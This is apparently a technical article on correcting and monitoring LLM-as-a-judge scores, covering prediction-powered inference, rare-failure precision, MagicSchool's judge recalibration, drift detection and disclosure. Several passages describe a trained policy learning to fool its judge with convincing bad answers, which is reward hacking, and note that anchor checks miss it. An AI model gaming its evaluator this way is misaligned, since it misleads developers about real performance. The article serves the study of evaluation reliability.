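Now suppose the policy learns to write more convincing bad answers. The judge's false-positive rate rises to 0.60 and its pass rate to 88%.

| | Before training | After training, old error rates | After training, new error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| False-positive rate used | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Estimated true rate | 77% | 89% | 80% |

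Correcting the scores with the old error rates makes the policy seem to have improved by 12 points, but the real gain is 3. The judge's uncorrected pass rate rose by 8 points, so the outdated correction is less accurate than no correction. Developers need to re-estimate the error rates on the current policy's answers.

Lee and colleagues show that a judge's previously measured error rates still apply if only the share of good answers changes. They no longer apply if training changes how likely the judge is to pass a bad answer, as it did in Wang's experiment with mathematics problems.

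Reusing error rates can even reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's scores as judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The correction made the result worse because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the shared error rates didn't account for this difference between the models.

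### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average error directly:

1. The judge grades all the answers.
2. People grade a random sample of them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The developer subtracts the human pass rate on the sample from the judge's pass rate on the same sample. The difference is the judge's average error.
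4. The developer subtracts that error from the judge's pass rate on all the answers.

Suppose the judge passes 88% of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 200, it passes 175 (87.5%) and people pass 158 (79%). The judge's pass rate on the sample is 8.5 points too high, and subtracting this from 88% gives an estimate of 79.5%. This is slightly above the human figure because the judge passed a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse.

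The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves for pass-or-fail verdicts. The method also works for numerical scores. But it has conditions:

- The sample must represent the answers that the developer wants to score. Adding extra bad answers helps to measure the false-positive rate, but it distorts the average error unless the developer reweights the sample.
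- The judge and its prompt must stay the same throughout.
- Old samples can mislead even if the judge's error rates haven't changed, because its average error also depends on how many answers are good.
- The human grades must be right. Otherwise, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, the developer measures agreement with the annotator and not correctness. If a persuasive answer fools both the annotator and the judge, the correction misses it.

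A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, usually between 0 and 1, based on how well its grades correlate with human grades. In the example above, the best weight would be about 0.72 before training and 0.53 afterwards. Before training, 200 human grades combined with 10,000 judge grades would be as informative as about 370 human grades alone. After training, they would be as informative as only about 240, because the policy has learned to exploit the judge's errors.

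With 200 human grades at each stage, the estimated improvement has a margin of error of about seven points. Developers can therefore rule out the false 12-point gain but can't confirm the real 3-point one. Grading answers to the same prompts at both stages should narrow the margin. Developers can also use the corrected score to decide when to stop training.

Researchers have begun to use prediction-powered inference with LLM judges. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search rankings, where people grade individual documents but the score applies to a whole query. The paper tests this adaptation on a public benchmark and a live product experiment.

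Correcting judges' scores with a small human-labelled sample doesn't always help. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' ratings in a study of AI and occupations. Adding the judges' scores didn't consistently improve precision, and the confidence intervals were wider than with human ratings alone. This is probably because even the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Very small samples are also risky, so the software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human-labelled items.

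### Rare failures

After deployment, developers often use judges to look for rare, serious failures. In this setting, "false positive" usually means a good answer that the judge flags. So far the term has meant the opposite, so this section calls a flagged good answer a false alarm.

Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and a judge catches 99% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 answers:

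- It flags 99 of the 100 harmful answers.
- It flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless answers.

Only 99 of the 2,097 flags are right, so the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) is about 5%. For half of the flags to be right, the judge could flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless answers.

Correcting the rate of rare failures is also difficult. The judge flags 2.1% of all answers, nearly all of them by mistake. If the developer estimates the false-alarm rate at 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimated failure rate doubles to 0.2%, and with an estimate of 2.1% it falls to about zero.

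A small random sample is little use either, since there is an 82% chance that 200 answers include no harmful ones. People can instead check the answers that the judge flagged, which measures its precision but not how many harmful answers it missed. Even if people check 3,000 unflagged answers and find no harmful ones, up to about 0.1% of unflagged answers could still be harmful.

A judge that flags few failures may therefore be missing many. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. When such a judge flags nothing, the true failure rate is largely unknown until people check some answers.

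### MagicSchool's production system

MagicSchool makes AI products used by millions of teachers and their students. Its judges flag problems such as unsafe advice, factual errors and excessive praise, and analysts use the flags to decide what to change. The judges raised far too many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second judge failed to confirm 94% of about 140,000 flags raised over six months.

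The team recalibrated 21 judges in three ways:

- **Unanimous panels.** For most of the judges, the same model grades the answer three to five times. The system raises a flag only if every run fails the answer, and it stops at the first pass to save money.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many of the judges now ignore borderline cases, single minor lapses or individual items on a checklist, and fail an answer only if the problem is clear or affects the answer as a whole.
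- **A model for each task.** For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades tone and GPT-5.4 checks mathematics.

After recalibration, the judges raised 88 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases, down from 4,002, while confirmed failures among the flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The recalibrated judges also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures.

Those severe failures were synthetic and deliberately obvious, so the result doesn't show how many real or subtle failures the system misses. Rohlfs and colleagues also chose the settings using the same 2,482 cases on which they report precision. They checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, so the two precision figures aren't strictly comparable. They also changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change helped most.

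Running the same model several times removes random false alarms but not consistent mistakes. The judge that checks whether an answer covers everything requested runs five times, yet all 20 of its remaining flags were wrong, almost half of the 45 false alarms left overall.

A unanimous-fail rule would also be a poor choice for training rewards, because a bad answer passes if even one run accepts it. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes the opposite rule for judges that rarely reject bad answers. Rejecting an output if at least four of 14 judges judged it bad cut the largest error to 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote. A correction based on human grades for five models' outputs cut it to 1.2%, but the grading took about 200 hours.

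### Has the judge changed?

One day, the pass rate of MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge fell from 97% to 11% because a vendor had upgraded the model behind the judge, not because the answers had become worse.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. The developer keeps a fixed set of human-graded answers, called anchors, and regularly has the current judge grade them again. Since the anchors never change, a shift in their scores means that the judge has changed. If only the scores on new answers shift, the likely cause is a change in the product.

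Checking for a shift after every new score creates false alarms, because each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to look significant. A common test with a 5% error rate raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's simulations in which nothing had changed. Li's test instead uses imaginary bets that the judge has changed, and raises an alarm if they multiply the initial stake by 20. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance of ever reaching that threshold is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. Li raises the threshold when testing several criteria at once.

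The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

Anchors can detect changes in the judge, but not reward hacking. If the policy learns to fool an unchanged judge, the anchor scores stay the same while the scores on new answers rise. Developers therefore also need fresh human grades to detect changes in the judge's accuracy on new answers.

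### Google's guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommended three checks for LLM judges in October 2026. The first is to have the judge score the same output several times, since large differences between the scores suggest an ambiguous rubric. The second is to compare the judge's verdicts with experts' using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The third is to use several judges, with a separate judge for each criterion and at least two models grading the same output.

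Google suggests that comparing judge models can reveal when evaluations are deteriorating, without immediate human review. This works if one judge changes and the other doesn't, but misses errors that both make. In the Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

An earlier Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, is more specific. It recommends 30 to 50 expert-graded samples, a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts, a final test on 15 to 20 new samples, and another check whenever the judge's model changes. Samples of this size can expose a badly worded rubric, but they are too small to measure error rates precisely. If 10 of 50 answers are bad and the judge passes three of them, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 7% to 65%.

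The guide also suggests saving time by having a model draft the grades for experts to revise. Experts may accept plausible mistakes in the draft, so this is a bad way to collect the human grades used to correct automated scores.

### What to disclose

Readers can't assess an automated score without knowing how the developer produced and checked it. The table gives an invented example for the trained policy described above.

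| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | GPT-4o wrote them from reference answers, and two physicians edited them |
| Which model judged | GPT-5.4-mini, with its exact version and prompt |
| Its relation to the policy | Different family from the policy (Qwen), same company as the rubric writer |
| The human sample | Physicians graded 200 random answers without seeing the judge's verdicts |
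| The judge's errors | It passed 25 of 42 bad answers (60%, interval 44% to 73%) and 150 of 158 good ones (95%, interval 90% to 97%) |
| Raw and corrected scores | 88% raw, 80% corrected (interval 74% to 85%) |
| When people last checked it | 1 December 2026, on answers from the final policy |

Fiedler also recommends stating whether the error rates come from the model being scored or from another model, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

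Developers should also report missing verdicts. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), an LLM judge made the right pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the 180 answers for which it gave a readable verdict. Counting its 30 unreadable verdicts as errors lowers its accuracy to 79.5%.
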